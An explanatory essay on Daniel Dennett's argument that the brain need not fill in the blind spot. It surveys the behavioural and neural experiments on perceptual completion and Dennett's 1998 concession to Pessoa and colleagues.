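# Dennett's denial of perceptual filling-in and its use in arguments about AI

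## Dennett's argument that the brain need not fill in the blind spot

Each human eye has a region that detects no light, yet people see no gap there. The usual explanation is that the brain fills the gap in with the surrounding color and pattern. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) disputed this in his book *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and more briefly in a 1992 paper. He argued that a brain can represent a region as colored without reproducing the color across it, so the unbroken look of a scene is no evidence that anything in the brain fills the gap. Although the argument is primarily about vision, it also supports illusionism, the view that experiences have no felt qualities and only seem to have them. It therefore bears on what an AI system's representations could be said to lack.

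### The blind spot

The blind spot is the region of the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and it has no light receptors. Ling, Silson and McIntosh (2021), in *Did you see it?*, place its center about 16° to the outer side of the point the eye is looking at and 2° below the horizontal, and put its size at roughly 6° by 7°. The size varies somewhat between people, and averaged 5.2° wide and 6.1° high among the nine participants in *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot in human visual cortex*. About ten full moons would fit side by side across a blind spot of that width.

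A reader can find the blind spot of the left eye by drawing a cross on a sheet of paper and a small dot about 6 cm to its left, closing the right eye, and looking steadily at the cross while moving the page slowly back and forth around 20 cm from the face. At some distance the dot vanishes, and blank paper appears in its place, with no hole or dark patch. *Is What You See What You Get?* (Crawford, 2004) gives a version in which a black bar runs through the spot, and the bar looks whole. Crawford also mentions that in 1832 the physicist David Brewster thought the effect remarkable enough to prove the existence of God.

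Each eye covers the part of the scene that the other eye's blind spot misses, so the blind spot needs explaining mainly when one eye is closed. Vision scientists use "perceptual completion" for cases where someone sees a feature in a region where the stimulus lacks it but the surroundings have it. Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998) point out in *Finding out about filling-in* that "filling-in" sometimes means only this, and sometimes means that the brain supplies the missing information. Nobody doubts that perceptual completion occurs. Dennett disputed the claim that the brain supplies the missing information, which is still the common view. Ling and colleagues, for example, describe completion at the blind spot as an active process of inference rather than a failure to notice that information is missing.

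### Blue, plaid and figment

In *Color for Philosophers* (1988), C. L. Hardin wrote that if the area around the blind spot is blue, the eye and brain fill in blue. For plaid, he wrote only that we are aware of no discontinuity. Dennett (1992), in *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, pointed to this difference in wording. To fill in plaid, the brain would have to continue every stripe across the gap and match the shades on the far side, and Hardin was evidently unwilling to say that it does. But people are just as unaware of their blind spots when they look at plaid as when they look at plain blue. Dennett asks why the brain would fill in the blue if it can do without filling in the plaid.

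This does little more than shift the burden of proof, because a brain might well treat plain colors differently from patterns. Still, the comparison makes it hard to infer directly from "I see no gap" that something filled the gap.

The image on the retina is the last stage of vision at which anything is colored in the way that a wall is colored, so the brain can't fill in a region with blue pigment. Dennett denies that anything else in the brain does pigment's job, and he calls the imagined substitute "figment". It would be present when a person sees color across an empty region and absent otherwise. Hardly anyone would defend figment by name, but Dennett suspects that people rely on it without naming it whenever they assume that a color someone sees must be spread out somewhere inside.

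### Three ways to store a color

If figment does not exist, "filling in" needs some other meaning, and Dennett looks for one in the ways that people and machines store pictures. A photographic slide of a parrot represents green feathers with green dye, which is color by colors. A bit map stores a separate value for every point. Color by numbers, as in a child's coloring book, stores the outline of each region and a single label for each region. Image compression programs do much the same. The "numbers" stand for any physical quantity a brain could use as a code, such as the firing rate of a group of cells.

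A square of 10 by 10 points, all one shade of pink, can be stored as a bit map or with a label. If the shade is numbered 97, the bit map holds 100 entries, each of them 97. The other code holds two opposite corners, (1,1) and (10,10), and one label, 97. To find the color at (4,7), a program using the bit map looks up the entry for that point and returns 97. A program using the label checks that 4 and 7 both lie between 1 and 10, which means the point is inside the square, and returns 97. The two codes give the same answer for every point in the square.

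Next, suppose that no input arrives from a block of 4 by 4 points in the middle. The bit map now has 16 empty entries, and a program that looks up (5,5) finds nothing until some process writes 97 there. A process that copies from neighboring points needs two rounds, one for the 12 points around the edge of the block and one for the 4 inside. A block of 8 by 8 would need four rounds. The label needs no change, because the corners still enclose the missing block and (5,5) still comes out as 97.

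Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle. The content is what it represents about the world, here that the square is pink all over. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content. The two codes have the same content but different vehicles, so nobody could tell from the content alone which code was in use. Dennett gives an even simpler example. A sentence about the moon going round the earth represents continuous motion without itself moving.

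Dennett thinks that people constantly infer features of a representation (the vehicle) from features of what it represents (the content). In a 1976 experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau, a red spot flashed briefly and then a green one flashed a short distance away. Observers saw a single spot move across and turn from red to green partway. On ordinary materialist assumptions, something in their brains must have represented a moving spot, but it doesn't follow that their brains produced a series of intermediate frames, like a film. After the second flash, the brain may have settled on the interpretation that one spot had moved and changed color partway across.

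Introspection can't decide the matter either, because it gives a person the content but no information about the vehicle. It also can't rule out that the two resemble each other. Dennett mentions Roger Shepard's work on mental rotation, in which people felt that they were turning a shape round in their heads, and later measurements of timing partly confirmed that they were. So the vehicle sometimes does resemble the content, but it takes an experiment to find out.

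### Why nothing has to turn the code back into color

Even a reader who accepts all of this may feel that the brain must fill in the color at some point, especially in neon color spreading, an illusion in which red lines make the empty space between them glow pink, although there is no pink in the image on the retina. Dennett suggests that one circuit in the brain marks out a shape, another produces a color label, "pink #97", and the label then attaches to the whole shape. The natural objection is that we see pink, not an outline with a number in it, so something must carry out the instruction and turn the label into pink.

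If a later stage of the brain turned the label into a patch of something pink, the patch could affect what the person says, remembers or does only if other processes detected its color. Those processes would then produce a code for pink, which the brain already had. *Consciousness Explained* states the general rule that the brain has to make each discrimination only once. Presenting the result a second time would make sense only if there were an inner viewer who had not yet seen it. Dennett calls the place where such a viewer would sit the Cartesian theater, after René Descartes, and his main claim about the brain is that it contains no such place.

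In *Seeing is Believing*, Dennett (1996) makes the same point about order in time. If someone cuts a film into single frames, shuffles them, and numbers each by its place in the film, any process that can compare the numbers can work out the full order without anyone splicing the frames together or running them through a projector.

His best-known example is a room whose wallpaper repeats one portrait of Marilyn Monroe hundreds of times. Sharp vision covers only a small area at the center of gaze, so a visitor can look directly at just a few of the portraits. Away from that center the eye cannot tell a Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob. The visitor nevertheless sees hundreds of identical Marilyns at once. Dennett considers it a virtual certainty that the brain does not copy the one sharp portrait hundreds of times over an inner picture of the wall. It identifies a few, receives no sign that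 the others differ, and labels the region "more Marilyns". (Whether the visitor's experience is then some kind of illusion is a separate dispute.)

Dennett's example of wallpaper covered in identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe is good evidence that a brain can represent detail without rendering it, but weaker evidence about the blind spot. Copying a detailed face hundreds of times would take a lot of work for little benefit, whereas extending a plain color a few degrees across the brain's visual map might take almost none. The eye also sends some information about the distant portraits, but none from the blind spot.

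Dennett draws a general rule from such cases, the Thrifty Producer Principle: if no one is going to look at something, don't waste effort providing it. He adds that the brain has never received signals from the part of the retina at the blind spot, so it did not develop processes to handle them. Because it has no such "epistemically hungry agencies", as he calls them, nothing in the brain detects that the signals are missing. He compares this to anosognosia, a condition in which patients are unaware of their own deficit, and says that everyone with normal sight has a tiny amount of it.

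Both steps are open to question. The principle gives reason to doubt a display that exists only for an inner viewer, but not a signal that spreads across a map because later stages of vision use it there, for example to find an object's edges. And although the brain gets no signals from the left eye's blind spot, it does get signals about the same part of the scene from the right eye. Cells that respond to that part of the scene could therefore exist, and whether they respond when the right eye is closed is an empirical question.

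### "It really seems pink to me"

The points made so far about codes do not answer one objection that Dennett sets out. According to this objection, for something to seem pink to a person, a real seeming-pink must take place, and that cannot consist merely in the person's judging that something seems pink. So there must be something extra, a subjective pink, on which the judgment rests.

Dennett rejects the second step. Someone who says "I'm not just saying it, it really does seem pink to me" is insisting that they are sincere, which makes sense. But the argument depends on a different contrast, between merely judging that something seems pink and its really seeming pink, and Dennett can find no coherent meaning in that contrast. He then makes a weaker claim, that those who think it has a meaning must at least explain what it is.

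This claim goes well beyond the rest of the paper. A person could agree that the brain uses labels, that nothing decodes them and that there is no inner viewer, and still hold that there is more to seeing pink than making a judgment. The examples of the parrot, the film frames and the wallpaper are all about vehicles, so they don't settle whether content of this kind comes with a felt quality. The denial of "real seeming" also doesn't help settle what happens in the visual cortex at the blind spot, because it is compatible with either answer.

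### Ignoring, labeling and spreading

On the blind spot itself, Dennett says two things within a few lines: that the region is "already labeled", and that it "is simply neglected". Pessoa and colleagues noticed that these are different hypotheses. With the rival view that Dennett opposed, there are three:

- Ignoring. The brain has no representation devoted to the blind spot, and no later process reacts to the lack of one.
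- Labeling. The brain does represent the region, with a single marker such as "blue" or "more of the same" that applies to all of it at once.
- Spreading. A signal for the color or pattern extends point by point over the part of a brain map that corresponds to the blind spot, as in a bit map.

If neural filling-in means that the brain supplies some signal for the missing region, then the brain avoids it only by ignoring the region. A label for the blind spot would be a weak form of neural filling-in, and a spreading signal would be a strong form. Dennett says that the brain's job is "finding out" and not "filling in", but he applies this slogan to both ignoring and labeling, which obscures the difference between them.

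Dennett's remarks about ignoring and labeling can be fitted together. If the brain labels a whole wall "plaid", the label also covers the blind spot, which then needs no label of its own. This works when the spot lies well inside a uniform surface, but less well when the edge of an object runs into the spot, because the brain then has to settle where the edge goes before any label can apply. Crawford, who defends Dennett, keeps the two ideas apart, using ignoring to explain the blind spot and labels to explain most other kinds of completion.

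A cell that responds to the blind spot's part of the scene when only the eye with that blind spot is open would count against the idea that the brain ignores the gap, but the cell could still be part of a label. To support spreading, an experimenter has to show that the signal is laid out in space.

### What Dennett left open

Whether the brain attaches one label to a region or repeats a value across an array is, Dennett writes, "a good empirical question, and I will not prejudge it". Pessoa and colleagues quote a similar disclaimer from *Consciousness Explained* alongside a harsher remark in the same book, which calls the idea of filling in "a dead giveaway" of lingering belief in the Cartesian theater. But if the brain might really repeat the value across an array, a scientist can propose that it does without believing in an inner viewer. In 1998 Dennett admitted to some errors on the subject.

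Dennett also described what kind of finding would count against him. In 1993, while the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran was publishing experiments in favor of filling-in, Dennett proposed looking for effects that depend on the brain having represented the intermediate steps, not just the conclusion. In the 1992 paper, he wrote more specifically that it would "certainly be impressive" if the color in neon color spreading turned out, under some conditions, to bleed slowly from the red lines to the illusory border. A signal that travels from point to point, like the copying process in the 10 by 10 square, takes longer to cross a larger region, whereas a label can apply to the whole region without spreading across it.

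## Experiments on what observers see

Dennett's test was to look for an effect that depends on the detail itself. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) took the idea from Béla Julesz's random-dot stereograms. In these, each eye sees a field of random dots, and the two fields are identical except that one patch is shifted slightly sideways in one of them. People see that patch at a different depth from the rest. To find it, the brain has to match individual dots between the eyes, so it can't have already discarded the dots and kept only the generalization that there are more dots over there. Dennett admitted that he hadn't thought of a comparable experiment for the blind spot, but said Ramachandran would find one if anyone could.

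People's reports of what they see cannot pass this test by themselves, because the experience of filling-in would fit either symbols or interpolation, as *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019) also points out. Tasks with right and wrong answers are better evidence, but only if the answer depends on the detail. If a person can do the task just by knowing that a region is striped, good performance fits a label as well as it fits stripes laid out across a map.

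### A gray square on twinkling noise

Ramachandran and Gregory (1991), in *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision*, produced a temporary scotoma, or blind region, in four people with normal sight. The participants stared at a spot 6° to the side of a gray square, which was 1.5° wide and set on a background of twinkling dots with the same average brightness. Across 40 trials, the square vanished from view after an average of 5.04 seconds, and twinkling dots took its place.

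The observers often described the change as gradual. Once the square's borders had faded, the twinkle moved inward over two or three seconds, as a spreading signal might. Dennett called such reports "telling (if not quite conclusive)", because a brain can't attach a label gradually, but he noted that the process might only seem gradual.

The experimenters found stronger evidence that the brain was not just ignoring the region when they replaced the whole display with plain gray. Observers then saw a square of twinkling dots where the gray square had been, for 2.44 seconds on average. When the original background twinkled at about 10 Hz instead of 30, the patch twinkled more slowly too. If the brain had only been ignoring the region, observers should have seen nothing there on a blank screen. Ramachandran and Gregory concluded that the brain had probably built a representation of the twinkle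 inside the region, but they also suggested that the twinkle might instead change the state of the surrounding part of the visual system, which then induces twinkle in the middle.

According to Pessoa and colleagues, Hardage and Tyler (1995) later found that the filling-in and the leftover twinkle depend on different spatial and temporal properties of the display. That suggests two mechanisms. If so, the leftover twinkle is poor evidence about what happened while the square was on the screen. It does act like a real signal, though. In *The Lingering Effects of an Artificial Blind Spot*, Morgan, McEwan and Solomon (2007) placed real twinkling texture on top of the leftover twinkle and measured how well people could tell contrasts apart. Performance depended on both the real contrast and the strength of the leftover twinkle. The leftover twinkle also transferred from one eye to the other, so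 it arises in the cortex, not the retina. This is close to what Dennett asked for, since there is no obvious reason that a bare label "twinkling" would change how well people tell contrasts apart.

In another display, Ramachandran and Gregory used a pink background with twinkling black dots, and a gray square with black dots that moved sideways. On average, the pink took 2.83 seconds to fill in the square and the twinkle took 4.05. In between, people saw the moving dots on pink, although the square on the screen was still gray. If the brain were ignoring the whole square, the gray and the moving dots would have disappeared together. The brain could produce the mixture by labeling color and texture separately, or by spreading a separate signal for each.

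Some other results fit labels better. When the background was yellow and a thin black ring lay inside the gray square, the yellow filled the inside of the ring as well. Ramachandran and Gregory thought "paint" might be a better metaphor for this than "filling in". But a signal that spreads inward and stops at borders should have stopped at the ring, unless the line was too thin to block it. When the background was typed text, all four observers saw the square fill with text they couldn't read, as one would expect from a label such as "more text". This is weak evidence because, as Crawford notes, the effect occurs only in peripheral vision, where people can't make out the letters anyway.

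After the square had vanished from view and people saw only twinkling dots, the experimenters swapped it for another one slightly to the left or right. People saw movement and gave its direction correctly on 75 of 80 trials, so the brain had kept a record of the first square's position even while the twinkle filled it in.

Ramachandran and Gregory ended with the natural blind spot. When they placed a broad red ring so that its inner edge just overlapped the edge of the spot, people saw a solid red disk. When they added several thin red rings around it, the blind spot seemed to contain rings instead. A process that copies the nearest color inward would produce plain red both times, so the brain must use information from farther out. It might apply a label such as "more rings", or it might spread patterns inward as well as colors.

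### The dispute with Churchland and Ramachandran

In the chapter *Filling in: Why Dennett is Wrong*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland and Ramachandran describe a page covered with identical rings. If the hole of one ring falls in the blind spot, that ring looks like a solid disk. It also "pops out", catching attention at once as the odd item on the page. They argue that if the brain had assumed "more of the same", it would have assumed another ring, and that if it had ignored the gap, there would have been no reason for this ring to stand out from its neighbors.

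Dennett replied that "more of the same" is ambiguous. The brain might extend the pattern of the page, which gives another ring, or the color next to the gap, which gives a disk. He said he could not have predicted which, but he learned from the experiment that the brain relies on the nearby color here and reaches its conclusion early enough for the disk to pop out. This is a fair answer, because pop-out requires only that the brain has classified the item as a disk, not that it has represented red at every point. But the brain extends the nearest color when the page is full of rings and a wider pattern when thin rings surround the blind spot. If "more of the same" fits both results, it predicts very little.

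The best case for Dennett's view is a bar that is red above the blind spot and green below it. People see one complete bar but no border between the colors, and they can't say where the red ends. In a bit map, every point in the gap would have to be marked red, green or a mixture. Dennett suggests that the brain may conclude only that there is a single bar with a red top and a green bottom, without settling where the color changes. There would then be no fact about where the border lies, just as there is no fact about whether Shakespeare's Falstaff had a sister. He accepts that the brain might instead represent a border that people can't report.

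Churchland and Ramachandran also described people with scotomas caused by damage to the visual cortex. When these patients looked at a checkerboard that began to flicker, the part they saw inside the scotoma began to flicker a few seconds later. A column of small, closely spaced X's seemed to continue through the scotoma, but a column of large, widely spaced ones did not. Churchland and Ramachandran took such delays, and the patients' insistence that they really saw the patterns, as evidence that filling-in is a visual process rather than a mere judgment.

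Dennett did not mean to deny that the process is visual. He says that someone who watches a dog walk behind a picket fence sees a whole dog, although the brain need not draw in the hidden parts. He also agrees with Churchland and Ramachandran that the brain provides something at the blind spot, because jumping to a conclusion adds content. He denies only that the brain first paints in the region and then uses the paint as evidence for the conclusion.

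In *Ships in the night*, Akins and Winger (1996) think that the two sides are talking past each other. They take the central issue to be how a person's visual experience relates to the representations in that person's brain, and they find weaknesses in Dennett's account of this relation. For example, he treats the content of experience as transparent to the person who has it, but he also says that people misdescribe their own visual experience, and he needs to reconcile these two claims.

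### Aftereffects

Researchers can use aftereffects to learn how a stimulus affected the visual system without asking people to describe it. Someone who watches dots drift down for a while and then looks at stationary dots sees them drift up. In an experiment that Pessoa and colleagues describe, Murakami (1995) had people watch motion that seemed to continue through the blind spot of one eye. He then tested the same part of the scene through the other eye and found an aftereffect. Motion that no receptor had registered had therefore changed a part of the visual system that serves both eyes.

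This aftereffect is hard to explain if the brain ignores the blind spot. But it doesn't establish spreading, and Pessoa and colleagues say that the brain need not have represented the motion as a map. A single signal meaning "downward motion here" might be enough if it reached the cells that produce the aftereffect.

An earlier experiment by Cumming and Friend (1980) gave the opposite result for tilt. After staring at tilted stripes, people see vertical stripes as leaning the other way. Stripes that crossed the blind spot looked complete, but the size of this aftereffect suggested that the completed part did not contribute to it. Pessoa and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the brain may complete stripes at a later stage than the one responsible for tilt aftereffects. If so, motion and stripes may be completed at different stages.

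Similar experiments have tested color. When the border of a colored region is held still on the retina, by moving the image with the eye, the border fades and the region appears to take on the surrounding color. Piantanida (1985) used this method to make a dark region look yellow. The illusory yellow reduced people's sensitivity to a flickering blue light as much as real yellow light did. Nerger and colleagues (1993) made a red disk look yellow. This changed which mixture of light, shown on the disk, looked neither reddish nor greenish, but not how strong an added flash had to be for people to notice it. They concluded that the filled-in color affects a later stage of color processing but not the earliest one.

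So filled-in color has measurable effects of its own. The brain signal that carries it could still be called a label, but this label would have to act on other color signals just as a signal for real yellow does. Neither experiment measured whether the signal is laid out in space. Greg Davis and Jon Driver argued in 1997 that illusory color spreading helps to control where people focus their attention, but their work didn't measure this either. The spreading could guide attention by marking several patches as parts of one surface, and a single label would be enough to do that.

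### How fast brightness spreads

If brightness spreads inward from an edge, it should take longer to reach points farther away. Paradiso and Nakayama (1991) tested for this delay. Pessoa and colleagues report that the experimenters flashed a bright disk for 16 milliseconds and then, after a variable pause, flashed a mask of thin lines for another 16. With a pause of 50 to 100 milliseconds, the middle of the disk looked much darker. With a longer pause, the mask had little effect, as if the brightness had already arrived. When the mask was a circle inside the disk, the center looked dark, as if the circle had blocked brightness spreading in from the edge. The farther the mask was from the disk's edge, the later it had to appear to have its greatest effect.

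The results fit a signal that starts at the edge and travels inward at 110 to 150 degrees per second, or 6.7 to 9.2 milliseconds per degree. Such a signal would cross 2° in about 13 to 18 milliseconds and 4° in about 27 to 37. In a blind spot 6° wide, signals from opposite sides would each travel 3° and meet in the middle after about 20 to 28 milliseconds. Producing a label also takes time, but there is no reason for that time to grow by a fixed amount with each degree of distance.

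If the circle divided the disk into two regions with separate labels, that would explain the dark center, but not why the best moment for the mask depends on its distance from the edge. Paradiso and Nakayama also considered whether the mask suppresses the disk by inhibiting neighboring cells, and found this implausible. Further support for their account comes from a different method. When the area around a gray patch grows lighter and darker, the patch seems to change in the opposite direction, but only if the changes are slow. Rossi and Paradiso (1996) found that larger patches need slower changes, as expected if a signal has to travel inward from the edge.

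This is the best behavioral evidence for spreading, although it concerns ordinary brightness perception rather than a gap, since light fell on every part of the disk. It makes spreading at the blind spot more plausible, because the visual system would already have a process that could do it. That process can't by itself explain the slow filling-in of the gray square. Spreading at this speed would cover the 0.75° from the square's nearest edge to its center in 5 to 7 milliseconds, but the twinkle took two or three seconds to move in.

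### Trust in filled-in detail

Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, found that people trusted what they saw in the blind spot more than what they saw outside it when the two looked the same, though they might be expected to trust both equally or the blind spot less. They showed 100 people two striped disks at once, one on each side of the point they were looking at, and used shutter glasses to control which eye saw which disk. Participants had to choose the disk with unbroken stripes. Some disks had a small inset of stripes at right angles to the rest, but an inset in the blind spot was invisible, so the disk looked unbroken.

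When both disks looked unbroken, the sensible choice was the one outside the blind spot, because the one inside it could contain an unseen inset. Yet across the experiments, people were 13.8% more likely to choose the disk in the blind spot. In one experiment, they had to pick the disk with the inset, and they favored the one outside the blind spot. This reversal shows that they took the filled-in stripes as the better example of unbroken stripes, rather than simply preferring the blind spot's location.

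Two percepts that look alike can thus affect a decision differently, so some part of the brain must treat them differently. Ehinger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the brain predicts the stripes from their surroundings, and that the result is less noisy in the blind spot because no input arrives there to contradict the prediction. This would fit Dennett's view that nothing in the brain registers the signals as missing, but it also requires the brain to predict something about the region. The prediction could be a label or a pattern laid out in space, and we can't tell which from the choices people made.

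People do not trust every kind of completion. Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026), in *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, tested lines whose middle was missing, hidden behind a disk, or supplied by an illusory contour. In one experiment, people tended to report that the hidden and illusory lines were continuous, but about nine times out of ten they were more confident about a fully visible line. They were no more confident about the completed lines than about a line with an open gap. Baykan and colleagues conclude that confidence depends on whether people notice missing information, and that they don't notice it at the blind spot.

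Peripheral vision raises a similar question, because it seems far more detailed than the eye's poor resolution there would allow. Michael Cohen, Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher argued in 2016 that people see more than the handful of objects they can attend to or remember, but still much less than they think. They proposed that the brain represents much of a scene through summaries, such as the general texture of a crowd or a wall. In *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026), Beatson, Metzger and Toscani doubt that mistaken beliefs explain all of the apparent richness, and argue that the visual system may also extend detail outward from the center of gaze.

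The uniformity illusion can be used to test where such an extension happens. When someone stares at the center of a pattern whose outer elements differ from the central ones, the whole pattern comes to look like the center. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of Dennett's Marilyn wallpaper. In *The Illusion of Uniformity Does Not Depend on the Primary Visual Cortex*, Suárez-Pinilla, Seth and Roseboom (2018) used striped patches at different tilts and then measured the tilt aftereffect in the periphery. The aftereffect followed the real tilt of the peripheral patches, not the uniform tilt that people had seen, even when the illusion had lasted a long time. A physically uniform pattern shown for the same durations did produce an aftereffect to the uniform tilt. So the brain had not copied the central tilt into the early stage that produces this aftereffect. This supports Dennett's account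 of the wallpaper, although a later stage might still hold a copy. It is weaker evidence about the blind spot, where the brain receives no real tilt to preserve.

### Perceived space around the blind spot

In his 1993 reply, Dennett mentioned another way to get a seamless view, which he called "pinching off". The brain might leave out the missing region and join its edges, as if someone pinched Tennessee out of a map printed on a rubber sheet so that Kentucky touched Alabama. This would need neither a label nor a spreading signal, but it would distort space. A bar 12° long that crossed a blind spot 6° wide would look only about 6° long.

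In 1995, Srimant Tripathy and colleagues tested how long bars appear when they cross the blind spot. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026), which Tripathy co-wrote, reports that earlier tests found little or no distortion, too little for the brain to be stitching the edges together. That rules out pinching off in its simple form but not ignoring, because the brain can record the correct positions of the bar's two ends without representing anything in between. Frank Durgin, Tripathy and Dennis Levi proposed in 1995 that the visual system treats the blind spot much as it treats a surface hidden behind an object. On that view, the brain can represent the bar as continuing without representing how each part of it looks, as with the dog behind the fence. But people can usually see what is hiding a half-hidden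 object, and at the blind spot they see nothing in the way.

Abbatecola and colleagues have designed more sensitive tests, with 32 people in each of three experiments. Participants judge the distance between two dots on either side of the blind spot, the size of a circle around it, and the curvature of a path of motion beside it. They make the same judgments away from the spot and with the other eye. The experiments test rival theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory, which ties experience to the structure of causes and effects within a system, predicts that space will seem altered at the blind spot, probably smaller. Two theories that base perception on the brain's internal models predict little or no shrinkage, and one of these predicts that judgments will be less consistent. The dots and circles stay more than a degree away from the spot to minimize interference from perceptual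 completion. The experiments can therefore show whether the blind spot changes perceived distance, but not how the brain represents a color or pattern that seems to cross it. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (2026) describes comparable tests that the same collaboration plans for people with damage to the visual cortex.

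## Recordings from the visual cortex and Dennett's concession

Most of the behavioral experiments couldn't show whether the signal for a missing region has a spatial layout. Recordings can, because the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3 are maps, in which neighboring neurons respond to neighboring points of the visual field. Each neuron has a receptive field, the part of the visual field where a stimulus changes how often the neuron fires. An experimenter can find the neurons whose receptive fields lie in the missing region and check whether they fire as if something were there. If they don't, the brain may be ignoring the region, or labeling it in another brain area. If they do, recordings from many points on the map can show whether the signal is laid out in space.

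### Contours, bars and textures

The 1998 article by Pessoa and colleagues relies heavily on three studies of this kind. The earliest, by von der Heydt and colleagues (1984), examined illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the brightness of the image doesn't change. In V2 of alert macaque monkeys, almost half the cells examined responded both to real bars or edges and to an illusory contour formed by the ends of a set of parallel lines. A typical cell didn't respond to two or three lines, but its firing rose as the experimenters added more, up to a ceiling, so it was not just reacting to single line ends. In other displays, notched dark shapes together suggested a rectangle. Firing dropped as the notches moved apart and fell sharply when only one was left. People also stop seeing the rectangle under these conditions. However, the study compared monkey cells with human reports,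 and von der Heydt's group avoided describing the cells as the source of the contour that people see.

Fiorani and colleagues (1992) studied the blind spot itself. With the right eye closed, the V1 cells assigned to the left eye's blind spot should have nothing to respond to. In anesthetized capuchin monkeys, about a fifth of such cells responded anyway. Some of them, which the experimenters called completion neurons, fired when a bar longer than the blind spot swept across it, but fired little or not at all when the bar lay on only one side. This contradicts Dennett's suggestion that the brain has nothing devoted to that region. But the experimenters used only bars, and an anesthetized monkey sees nothing. Frank Durgin raised another difficulty in a commentary on Pessoa and colleagues. Fiorani's group had found the same sort of firing when an object hid the middle of a bar. People don't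 see the hidden part of a bar, so this firing alone can't make a line visible.

De Weerd and colleagues (1995) studied the same slow filling-in as Ramachandran and Gregory. They showed people a texture with a plain hole in it, 8° from the point of gaze. As the hole's width grew from 1° to 12.8°, the time people needed to see it fill in rose steadily. Two awake rhesus monkeys then looked at the same patterns while the experimenters recorded from cells in V2 and V3, with the hole centered on each cell's receptive field. At first the cells fired less than they did for an unbroken texture. Over several seconds their firing climbed to about the same level, which took roughly as long as people took to see the hole fill in. The monkeys earned rewards for keeping their eyes still and didn't report what they saw, so nobody knows whether the hole vanished for them at that moment. The experimenters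 also didn't follow the signal from the edge of the hole to its center.

All three studies infer that if the activity of some neurons looks like what people see, it explains what people see. The vision scientist Davida Teller had spelled out this inference. Pessoa and colleagues list several ways it can fail. The match may hold for only one kind of completion, the cells may be too few or too varied, and activity elsewhere in the brain may change their effect. In one of their examples, experimenters masked part of the scene shown to cats and stimulated the area around it, and receptive fields in V1 grew about fivefold in area. This looked like a mechanism for filling-in, but it took around ten minutes, whereas people fill in a patch within seconds. Another laboratory found no growth.

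### The verdict in 1998

Pessoa and colleagues divided perceptual completion in two ways. They distinguished modal completion, in which the completed part has a visible quality such as color or brightness, from amodal completion, in which people perceive a hidden part as present but see no color there, as with a dog behind a fence. They also distinguished completing a boundary from completing a feature inside it. Both happen in the Kanizsa triangle, where black disks with wedges cut out of them make people see the outline of a triangle (a boundary) and see its inside as slightly brighter than the page (a feature). Some displays produce a bright patch with no clear outline, and others an outline with no brightening, which suggests that separate processes complete boundaries and features. A finding about one kind of completion may therefore not hold for another, and Pessoa and colleagues' main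 complaint about Dennett was that he applied "finding out" to all of them.

They found good evidence for neural filling-in in the strong sense, a signal laid out in space, for illusory contours and for brightness. The evidence for brightness came from the timing experiments of Paradiso and Nakayama and from recordings by Rossi and colleagues (1996) from V1 in anesthetized cats. Some cells changed their firing when only the light around a patch changed, even though the light in their receptive fields stayed constant. The cells' responses weakened when the surroundings changed more than about once a second, much as the illusion does in people.

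For motion seen across the blind spot, they found evidence of filling-in only in the weak sense, that the brain supplies some signal. For certain textures they sided with Dennett. They guessed that when small striped crosses make the area around them look striped too, the brain merely signals "more of the same". Kevin O'Regan, a psychologist who had argued similarly to Dennett, replied that there was no evidence for filling-in in the strong sense in any of these cases. They answered that the evidence was strong, though it fell short of proof.

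They wrote that it was not yet possible to say whether the brain ignores the blind spot or actively completes it. Fiorani's recordings had raised the possibility of active completion, but researchers still had to test awake animals with stimuli other than bars and compare the cells' firing with the animals' performance on a visual task.

### Filling-in without a final stage

Many scientists had instead inferred neural filling-in from what people see, without using recordings. Pessoa and colleagues rejected this reasoning, which relies on what they called analytic isomorphism, the doctrine that an explanation of a percept must find a final brain stage whose activity has the same structure as the percept. In one well-known illusion, two rectangles give off exactly the same light except close to their shared border, yet one looks brighter all over. A follower of the doctrine reasons that because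 people see two even surfaces with a step in brightness between them, some final stage in the brain must contain two even levels of activity with a step between them, so the brain must have filled in both surfaces.

Floyd Ratliff and Lawrence Sirovich had already objected in 1978 that activity near the edges might be all the brain needs. Pessoa and colleagues agreed that logic does not require more, and they also doubted that there is a final stage. Visual areas send signals back and forth, and the activity behind a percept may spread across several of them.

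They also thought that the doctrine had misled researchers. Mach bands are thin light and dark stripes that people see at either end of a gradual change in brightness. The usual explanation was that neighboring cells in the retina inhibit each other. This explanation predicts the strongest bands at sharp edges, where people see none. But recordings from retinal cells looked so much like what people see that researchers overlooked the problem for more than a hundred years.

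None of this counts against neural filling-in where experiments support it, because a signal can spread without any final stage. Each early visual cell responds to only a small part of the scene, and Pessoa and colleagues also suggested that spreading may be an efficient way to combine the cells' signals so that an animal can act on them. They accepted that spreading adds no new information, because the signals at a surface's edges are already enough to work out its brightness.

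### Dennett's reply and the 200-millisecond objection

In his commentary in the same issue, *No bridge over the stream of consciousness*, Dennett opened with praise and then conceded that Pessoa and colleagues had corrected errors that "betrayed my ignorance of a wealth of empirical and theoretical work". He accepted that various kinds of filling-in appear to occur in the brain. He was glad, though, that they had noted his suggestions for experiments that would disprove his "hunch", and he admitted that he should have known some had already been done.

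Dennett gave up his general prediction that the brain doesn't fill in, but his case against the Cartesian theater survived. So did his distinction between content and vehicle, since his critics relied on it too. He also welcomed their attack on analytic isomorphism. In his view, neuroscience has to explain why people believe that a region is filled in, and real filling-in will be part of the explanation in some cases but not others.

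Dennett then objected that the eye seldom rests on one point for more than about 200 milliseconds, so an effect that takes longer to develop can't be part of normal vision. Ramachandran and Gregory's gray square took about five seconds to vanish, so whatever happened in the brain during that time doesn't explain why ordinary scenes look seamless. He allowed that such effects might hold clues to the first moments of a normal glance, but he urged great caution in drawing that inference.

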